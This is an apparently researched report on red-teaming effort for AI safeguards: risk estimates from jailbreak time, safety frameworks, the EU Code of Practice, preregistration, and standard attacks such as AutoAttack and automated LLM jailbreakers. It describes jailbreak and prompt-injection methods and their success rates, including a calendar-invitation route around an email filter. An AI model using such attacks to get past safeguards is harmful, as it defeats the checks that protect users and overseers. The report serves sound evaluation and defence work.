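A margin can make up for some of this, but researchers disagree about whether testers need one. Google DeepMind wrote in April 2025 that the right amount of elicitation was an open question, and that exceeding the attackers' effort was likely to be too conservative. That view is reasonable if attackers and testers have the same tools at the same time. But attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. If the cost of an attack halves every six months and a model stays in use for 18 months, an attacker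 at the end can do eight times as much with the same money. Testers would need to spend eight times the attacker's present budget to match that.

A developer who hosts a model can repeat the test every few months and fix the weaknesses it finds, so a small margin in attack strength may be enough. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a developer who releases them can't calculate the margin from a fixed period of use. Putting no deliberate limit on the attacker makes more sense in that case.

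### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI and Redwood Research, wrote one for an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. Their method converts the time testers need to get past the safeguards into an estimate of harm per year.

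Experts first write a set of requests that represent the path to the harm. Testers then try to get answers, which the developer grades from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as a model without safeguards). This gives a curve for each tester showing the total number of requests fulfilled over time.

Account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer measures them separately. The developer tells testers when they would have been banned but lets them keep their accounts, and adds a time penalty instead. A second team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts.

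The test needs a similar adjustment to account for daily repairs to the safeguards. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get answers to the whole list of requests in an afternoon, but a real novice could use only a few answers a day and might lose the jailbreak overnight. The developer in the example therefore updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

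The next step is to calculate the risk. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The expected harm per year is:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Safeguards delay the attacker. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day without safeguards, and needs an extra time *E*(*r*) to get *r* requests past them, then:

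$$p_{\text{with safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{\text{without}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The attacker has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later, when more people have given up. The harm due to the model is *R* with the safeguarded model minus *R* in a world without the model. (The paper's formula for a world without the model contains the success curve for the unguarded model, which must be a slip.)

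Suppose 50 people a year try to cause some harm, and anyone who completes the work has a 10% chance of success. With an unguarded model, the work takes 60 days and 120 requests. The testers need half a day to get each request past the safeguards, which adds 60 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 180 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 40% | 2.0 |
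| Safeguards, as the testers measured them | 120 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Safeguards, if attackers find a universal jailbreak in 12 days | 72 | 32% | 1.6 |

By the testers' result, the model adds 0.4 successful attacks a year. But one person who tested Anthropic's classifiers took 100 hours, or about 12 working days, to find a universal jailbreak. If the attackers in this invented example can do the same and then need no extra time per request, the model adds 1.5 a year, nearly four times as many. A red team that stops too soon can therefore make a model look safe enough to release when it isn't.

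Clymer and colleagues say that testers should be more skilled on average than the attackers, have at least the same information and resources, and earn a bonus for breaking the safeguards. Testers should not own shares in the company, since a failed release could cost them money. They can choose the easiest requests first and see the score of each answer, advantages that a real novice wouldn't have.

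Testing also continues after release, when many more people are looking for jailbreaks. Testers may spend months searching, follow social media, and buy jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them. In one simulation with example values, the risk passed the acceptable limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer who always responds within a month would act in time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this approach wouldn't work for a harm that someone could cause in a few days.

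They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers only novices working alone, and it assumes that time is the only obstacle a model removes, that attempts are independent, and that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. Even so, a developer who uses it has to state how many attackers there are and how long they persist. A critic can then change either number and see whether the decision changes, which isn't possible when the developer reports only that testers spent 1,000 hours.

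### What developers have committed to

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test and control dangerous models. The non-profit SaferAI rated twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), using several criteria that relate to the strength of tests.

| What the framework should contain | Highest scores | The rest |
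|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches what attackers could do | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| A measurable threshold for safeguards | None above 10% | |
| Tracking of outside changes, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | Ten at 10% or less |
| Allowance for later gains from fine-tuning and tools | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven at 10% or less |
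| Repetition of safeguard tests by outsiders | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | Ten at 10% or less |

OpenAI scored highest on elicitation because it described several methods in some detail. Anthropic and Microsoft recognised that their testing should match realistic attackers, but gave no figures. Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models was that people with "realistic access levels and resources" should be highly unlikely to consistently get seriously harmful help from them. This is the threat-matching approach, but Anthropic still decides what is realistic. No framework included a measurable limit for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

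A few companies planned for attackers to improve. Microsoft committed to retesting models at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools, and Meta noted that money may become less of a barrier to misuse.

The scores depend partly on the raters' judgement and cover only written commitments, so they don't show whether a company tests harder than its framework requires. Some of the documents have also changed, including Anthropic's policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a substantial rewrite in February 2026, so the company's scores apply to an older version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a section on outside review of the company's risk reports, including reviewers' access and timing. An outside reviewer could ask why testers stopped when they did. Since April, the trust that oversees Anthropic has been able to request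 such a review and has had to approve the choice of reviewers.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to stay vague about testing effort, because it would be easier to prove that a company broke a promise of 2,000 hours of expert attack than a promise of "realistic" testing.

### The EU Code of Practice

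The most detailed official rules on testing effort are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but as CSET explains, EU regulators presume that companies that follow the code comply with the AI Act, which is a strong incentive to sign. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was to begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

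The full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They must at least match what the relevant misusers could do, and give the model the tools and scaffolds it would have in normal use. They must also test safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and do so more thoroughly when their safety argument depends more on those safeguards. The "at least" requirements set minimums but don't specify how far above them companies should go.

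Testers must have adequate access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find bugs or refusals that lower the scores. The Code describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time for most risks and methods. Independent outside testers must get adequate resources too. A company can do without outside testers if its model is no riskier than one already judged acceptable, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

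Twenty business days is a short time to attack a strong safeguard. Three people working eight hours a day would have 480 hours. The bounty on Anthropic's production classifiers turned up roughly one serious vulnerability per 1,736 hours. At that rate, the three would have a 24% chance of finding one, even if they spent no time on preparation or analysis. The Code offers twenty days only as an example, but companies may come to treat it as the standard.

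The Code describes one attacker in numbers, a team of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The team has its own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. Ten people working full time for three months would put in about 5,000 hours. But this description is for protecting model weights from theft, and companies don't have to use it when they test for jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. A similar description of the people who might misuse a model would make it much easier to check whether tests "match the relevant misusers".

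For now, outsiders will have trouble checking how strong an attacker a test assumed. Companies must keep detailed records of their evaluations for the EU's AI Office, which can ask to see them, but the public summary needs only a high-level description of the results. Readers therefore see the details only if companies choose to publish them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had published with the elicitation rules in the EU's Code of Practice. The practices it lists include flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in some weapons tests.

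### The US audit commitments

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The White House published the first deadlines in December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

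None of these five commitments specifies a number of testing hours, a computing budget or a type of attacker. The auditors also have no deadline. The January standards could cover testing effort, but they are internal, so the companies could set very different levels.

Competition between auditors could reduce the effort they put into attacks. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for the profession, partly to protect auditors who do the work properly from cheaper rivals who don't. The writer has a business interest in such rules, but the concern is reasonable. If one firm offers 2,000 hours of expert attack and another offers 50, a company could hire the second and still meet the December deadline.

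## Can the effort be fixed in advance or standardised?

Testers could commit to a level of effort before they see any results. Alternatively, the whole field could agree on a standard.

### What preregistration did for medicine and psychology

Researchers preregister a study by putting their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped archive before they collect any data. Readers can then compare the published study with the plan.

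*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health, so researchers could have reported success in about half of the later trials if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

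Registration began for all these trials at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain part of the drop. The later trials didn't use tougher comparisons, since a similar share used placebos in both periods. But a shortage of effective new heart drugs may have contributed.

The evidence from psychology is mixed. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, studied Registered Reports, a format in which a journal's reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 Registered Reports, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* reports a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies, less than half that in other studies.

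*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies, excluding Registered Reports, with 193 others on similar topics. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects, but they did have larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated the sample size they needed in advance. An earlier comparison that the paper cites found that 43% of preregistered studies had set a stopping rule beforehand, compared with 2% of the others.

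Larger samples and stopping rules would help safety tests, but a fall in positive results would not, because people testing their own defence hope to find no successful attacks. Review before the test could help even more, because a reviewer could reject a plan with only ten attempts per request before anyone saw its flattering result.

### Preregistering an AI evaluation

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations. Testers set their goals, choose their methods, and write and register a project plan. They then collect the data, analyse it and write a final report that explains every departure from the plan. They can register the plan privately and show it only to a review board, for example. The protocol allows exploration and changes of plan, as long as testers disclose them.

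Carro and colleagues illustrated the protocol for red teaming by fitting it to a 2023 study in which Casper and colleagues searched for prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods. Casper and colleagues had people label 20,000 statements, trained a classifier on the labels, and used it to train a model that writes prompts. GPT-3's answers were false 30% of the time with ordinary prompts and 74% with the generated ones.

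Casper and colleagues had not publicly registered a plan, and Carro and colleagues wrote their plan when they already knew the results, so its 70% success threshold is only an illustration. With 100 generated prompts, the margin of error around the 74% success rate is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate may have been below the threshold.

The example shows how much a plan can leave open. The plan gives a rough timetable of six months and the number of statements to label, but sets no limit on how long the attack may search. It requires the prompts to be "sufficiently diverse" without defining a measure of diversity, so someone had to decide afterwards whether prompts mostly about American politics and Russia were diverse enough. The choice of labeller also mattered. When ChatGPT supplied the labels, the reported rate was 76%, but the answers tended to be toxic or nonsensical, with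 no particular tendency to be false.

Carro and colleagues consider their protocol a poor fit for evaluations on very short timelines. These include some of the most important safety tests, such as those that government testers have to finish in the days before a release.

It is hard to tell how many safety tests have been preregistered. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has said that it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public database of evaluation results with a field for a preregistration link, which was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This doesn't prove that nobody preregisters, since the field is part of the database's own new format.

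Developers may have good reasons to keep a plan secret, for instance if it describes a dangerous capability. They could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone edits the document. Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding proposal, aims to make such commitments checkable and reports that almost nobody uses them yet. With a hash alone, a company could still register ten plans and reveal only the one that turned out well. To prevent this, a registry would have to link each plan to a particular test and show how many plans the company had filed for it.

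#### Committing before the next model exists

Researchers can query a language model as often as they like, so they can run an experiment in private, adjust it and then "preregister" it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to running the experiment on the next suitable model that a developer releases. The paper tests this on two research tasks where the true effect was zero but a researcher could create a false one by changing the prompt or settings.

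In March 2026, researchers registered 11 combinations of prompts and settings, along with rules for choosing the future model. Seven of the combinations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of those did not produce one on the next model, Grok 4.20. Seven cases is a small sample, but across 20 models, about 73% of the false effects on each task disappeared on the next model.

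When testers measure capabilities, they could develop prompts on one model and run them unchanged on the next, because a prompt that raised the first model's score by luck will often fail on the second. This method is less suitable for testing safeguards, because an attack written for one model and run unchanged on a later one is a static attack, and its failure is weak evidence of safety.

### A plan that leaves the attack open

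A preregistered plan for a security test can set the budget, the attacker's access, the stopping rule and the scoring, and leave the choice of attack to the testers. The main objection to preregistration is that nobody can write down an adaptive attack in advance, because testers have to study the defence, try something, see how it fails and think again. But most of the researcher degrees of freedom lie outside the choice of attack.

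In a hypothetical example, a filter removes hidden instructions from emails before an AI agent reads them. Its developers want to claim that a well-informed attacker achieves fewer than 10% of attack goals. They could register the following form on the day they finish the filter.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Attackers achieve fewer than 10% of their goals within the budgets below |
| Access | Attackers can send emails to the user, read the filter's code and see everything the agent does |
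| Goals | 100 goals that the developers have not seen, plus 30 others for practice |
| Automated attack | 500 target calls per goal, using the strongest attacking model the testers can get |
| Human attack | Three outside specialists for 40 hours each, with a bonus for every goal they achieve |
| Check on the attack | The automated attack also runs without the filter, and the test is inconclusive if it achieves fewer than 80 goals |
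| Stopping rule | Work on a goal ends only with a confirmed success or an exhausted budget |
| Scoring | Software checks the agent's log for the forbidden action, and success by any attacker counts |
| Decision | The claim stands if attackers achieve at most 4 of the 100 goals |
| Repairs | Any change to the filter requires a new test with new goals, and the developers publish both results |
| Report | Success rates at 1, 10, 100 and 500 calls, hours worked, attacking model, failed methods and every departure from the plan |

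The limit of four comes from the binomial distribution. If the true success rate were 10% and the goals were independent, the chance of four or fewer successes would be:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{100}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{100-i} \approx 2.4\%$$

With a limit of five, the chance would be 5.8%, above the usual 5% threshold.

The form doesn't restrict the method of attack. The testers can switch methods after every failure, but they can't stop after 1,000 unsuccessful calls, because they have committed to making up to 50,000. The rule on repairs prevents the developers from fixing the filter after a bad result and publishing only the next test.

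Suppose that the automated attack achieves 93 goals without the filter and all the attackers together achieve 3 with it, so the claim stands. Then one specialist notices that the filter ignores calendar invitations, and achieves 40 goals through them. The form allows attacks only by email, so the registered result is still 3%. But the developers have to report the calendar attack, and they can't honestly advertise the agent as safe from prompt injection. An unplanned attack that works is still a real finding, and reviewers should worry more about planned attacks that never took place.

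The form doesn't guarantee that the attackers are skilled. An agent without a filter may be so easy to break that mediocre attackers pass the check, and their failure against the filter would then be weak evidence that the filter works.

### Justifying the chosen effort

Someone still has to choose the 500 calls and 120 hours in the form. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of MIRI propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. For tests of an existing model, developers would have to argue that they had considered all the relevant ways it could cause harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also be unable to cause the real harm, and that they had brought out enough of the model's abilities. Predictions about future models need further assumptions, for instance that warning signs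 will appear early enough for testers to catch them.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the danger. For misuse, testers have to get more out of the model than criminals could. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify claiming this, especially if testers can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training while the public can't. For harm a model might cause by acting on its own, testers would have to get close to the limit of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart consider it unclear how anyone could currently justify claiming that.

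They also want regulators to be able to halt development when the justification is inadequate. They believe many of these assumptions can't be justified well today, so a regulator who applied that rule strictly might have to stop much of the work on advanced models at once. Someone who finds this too drastic could still require the list. The developers of the email filter would then have to explain why a real attacker would give up after 500 calls, or tell readers that they stopped there because they couldn't afford more.

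### The standard attack for image classifiers

Standardisation worked fairly well for image classifiers. AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020, runs four attacks and counts the classifier as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Testers have no settings to tune, so they can't weaken the test by choosing too few steps or a bad step size. One of the four attacks doesn't use the gradient, which helps when a defence hides the gradient. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by how many images they still label correctly under AutoAttack, and every classifier in a category is tested with the same limit on pixel changes.

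In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues credit standard attacks such as AutoAttack with largely solving the problem of unreliable evaluation for image classifiers. But AutoAttack is no substitute for studying an unusual defence and designing an attack for it, as Tramèr and colleagues did for thirteen defences. AutoAttack can show that a defence is weak, but surviving it is only a minimum test. RobustBench excludes some kinds of defence, including those with random steps, because AutoAttack may not measure their robustness reliably.

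Attack effort is harder to standardise for text than for images. A tester of image classifiers can limit how far each pixel may change, but *AdversariaLLM* (2025) points out that text has no natural equivalent, since a realistic attacker can type almost anything. A standard for language models therefore has to limit something else, such as the number of calls to the target model, time or computation.

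### Standards for language models

HarmBench and JailbreakBench gave researchers shared sets of harmful requests and ways to score the answers, but didn't settle how hard to attack. Feng and colleagues tried each HarmBench request up to 1,000 times, while He and colleagues stopped at 100 calls, so their success rates don't measure the same thing. *AdversariaLLM* lists HarmBench among the frameworks that don't track the attack budget. JailbreakBench stores the settings of each run, so readers can look them up.

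*AdversariaLLM* is a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich with 12 attacks and a companion package of 13 judges. It records the number of queries, the time and the FLOPs for every attack. It also separates the effort of finding an attack prompt from the effort of sampling many answers to it. This distinction matters because almost all of the effort in Best-of-N goes into sampling answers, while almost all of the effort in GCG goes into the search.

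The toolbox also fixes bugs that could give two teams different results even if they agreed on the budget and every other setting in advance. GCG searches for a sequence of tokens, but a real attacker sends text, which the model's software then splits into tokens. Some sequences can't result from any text. Older tools checked the attack string alone and missed cases where its edge merged with the neighbouring words. In 3,000 runs of GCG, a stricter check found 2% more impossible sequences, and these affected 94% of the runs. This and similar corrections raised the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 28% with the same attack, model and requests.

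The toolbox works mainly with open-weight models and doesn't yet directly support defences added around a model, such as separate filters. It makes attack effort visible, but the tester still chooses how much to use.

#### A candidate for a standard attack

Limbach and colleagues designed an attack to fill the role for language models that AutoAttack fills for images. A small language model writes attack prompts, the target answers them, and a judge scores how harmful the answers are. The attacking model then trains on pairs of better and worse prompts, and the cycle repeats. The attack needs only the target's answers, so it can be used on a model together with its filters and doesn't have to be redesigned for each defence.

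They gave almost all attacks the same budget of 512 answers per request and used 60 requests from JailbreakBench for training. These are the success rates on the other 40, for Llama 3 8B:

| Defence | Best of the other attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 72% | 80% |
| Circuit Breakers | 25% | 72% |
| Circuit Breakers and a detector | 20% | 57% |
| Latent adversarial training | 38% | 45% |

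The gain against Circuit Breakers is large, but the difference in the last row is about three requests. On the training requests, an older attack did slightly better than the new one against one undefended model. For the 40 new requests, the budget of 512 answers excludes the new attack's earlier training, though other attacks in the comparison also trained in advance.

Nasr and colleagues had broken Circuit Breakers on every HarmBench request with an attack that used much more compute than the new attack. The two results come from different requests and judges, but a developer whose model passed the new attack's test would still have no reason to think that stronger attacks would fail.

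The new attack learns from an automated judge, so it may learn to exploit the judge's errors. When a person labelled a sample of the flagged answers without knowing which attack had produced them, the new attack remained the strongest of those compared. But the labels also showed that automated judging can overstate the ASR by up to 213%, which makes the reported rate more than three times the corrected one. The correction assumes that the judge's errors on one request are independent. If the judge keeps making the same mistake on a request, even the corrected rate is too high.

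Limbach and colleagues also wanted to test commercial models. OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for red-teaming access, and they decided against attacking Anthropic's models for similar reasons. They instead tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model behind a content filter. The new attack succeeded on at least 85% of requests, according to the automated judge, compared with 27.5% for the best of the other attacks. An attack can't become a standard for closed models unless their developers allow outsiders to run it.

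### What reporting standards require

Reporting standards leave testers free to choose their effort but require them to disclose it. Reuel and colleagues say that a reader needs at least the maximum number of tokens and the temperature to repeat a test. For AI agents, they add the software used to run the test, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

In one database of evaluation results, 95.6% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked the token limit, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. The plan and the limits were missing for every result on agents. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a model's score on the same benchmark, developers had filled in none of the basic fields and outsiders had filled in about 17%. Some of the missing details may exist in papers that the database didn't capture. The database displays the gaps but has no penalty for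 them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how developers describe chemical and biological tests in the reports they publish with their models. It covers the quality of those descriptions, not whether the tests are strong enough, and it doesn't focus on red teaming. Under some of its criteria, one general statement can cover a group of tests. This saves repetition, but a developer who spent three weeks on one test and an afternoon on another could describe both with the same sentence.

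Government testers have also put off addressing attack strength. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from the international network of government testing bodies, excludes red teaming and even automated refusal tests. It mostly excludes agents too and refers readers to other guidance.

For tests of safeguards, a useful minimum to report would be the number of calls to the target per goal, the attacking model, the hours of human work, the attackers' access, the stopping rule and the judge. These would fit into one short table in a model report.

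### Objections to a fixed standard

Developers can train a model to resist a known set of attacks. The safety training that Ehghaghi and colleagues examined made a Qwen model harder to break with PAIR but easier to break with GCG. If PAIR had been the official test, this training would have improved the model's score.

An independent body could keep some attacks secret and publish separate results for the public and hidden ones. If a model failed on 2% of goals under the public attacks and 30% under equally strong hidden ones, the developer probably trained the model against the public attacks. But a company that hosts its own model receives every message the testers send, so a hidden attack may stay secret for only one test, and the body would have to keep inventing new ones.

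A fixed budget also becomes outdated. Kurakin and colleagues more than doubled their success rate against one target by switching to a newer attacking model, with the same number of queries. A standard that specified only the number of queries would have treated the two attacks as equal, and one that named the older attacker would soon have been too weak. The organisation that maintains the standard could revise the attack every year and run the old and new versions side by side once, so that readers could still follow the trend.

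Testers can also help readers by plotting the full curve of success rate against target calls, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend doing for token budgets. A reader who thinks 100 calls are too few can then check the success rate at 1,000, if the testers went that far.

The objection that a minimum becomes a maximum is harder to answer. A company that spends 60 days on an evaluation, when the EU's Code of Practice suggests 20, has higher costs and a greater chance of finding something embarrassing, but may get no more credit from a regulator. Independent attackers whose pay depends on success have a reason to continue past the minimum, but a bounty's terms affect who takes part and what they look for, as Anthropic's bounties showed. Testers could report what attackers had found by the required minimum and by the end, to show whether the minimum was enough.

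### Reporting every reasonable choice

Researchers can report results for every reasonable setting instead of agreeing on one. Psychologists call this multiverse analysis. If a safety test has four reasonable limits on attempts to choose from, three possible judges and two ways to treat technical errors, the researchers publish the results for all 24 combinations.

Much of this takes little extra work. Testers who store every answer can apply a lower limit on attempts or a different judge without attacking the model again, so one set of runs is enough for all 24 results. Using two attacking models, each at two levels of access, would require four sets of runs and give 96 results.

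The share of analyses that support a hypothesis is often informative in psychology, but averaging such results can mislead in a security test, because a developer could lower the average success rate by adding dozens of weak attacks. Where one option is a stronger attack, readers should look at the strongest result. For choices with no clearly right answer, such as between two equally accurate judges, the whole range is informative. Starace reported such a range on a small scale, giving the gaps between scaffolds under both ways of treating technical errors.

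### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Choice it removes | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | When to stop and which results to report | The planned budget is too small | Time to write the plan |
| Expert review of the plan | Setting a budget that is obviously too small | The attackers lack skill | Delay and reviewers' time |
| Declared assumptions | Leaving the effort unexplained | The explanation is poor but nobody acts on it | Outside experts |
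| Shared requests and judge | Which goals to test and how to score them | The attack is weak | Maintenance of the collection |
| Standard attack | Which attack to run and how to tune it | A tailored attack would succeed | Computing and regular updates |
| Reporting standard | Which details of the effort to leave out | Testers disclose a weak test | Record keeping |
| Full curve | Which single budget to quote | The largest budget is too small | Longer runs |
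| Hidden attacks | Training on the exact test | The attacks leak | A trusted body and new attacks |
| Attackers paid for success | Stopping at the required minimum | The prize attracts too few experts | Prize money and access |
| Multiverse analysis | Which judge or analysis to report | The list omits an important option | Little for stored answers, a lot for new attacks |

A university group with a new defence could register a one-page form, run a publicly available attack as a minimum and publish its logs for little more than it already spends. If it cannot pay outside specialists for 120 hours, it should claim only that the defence resisted the attacks the group ran. A company about to release a model to millions of people can afford the specialists, and it has less excuse for letting the team that built the safeguards decide when the attack is over.
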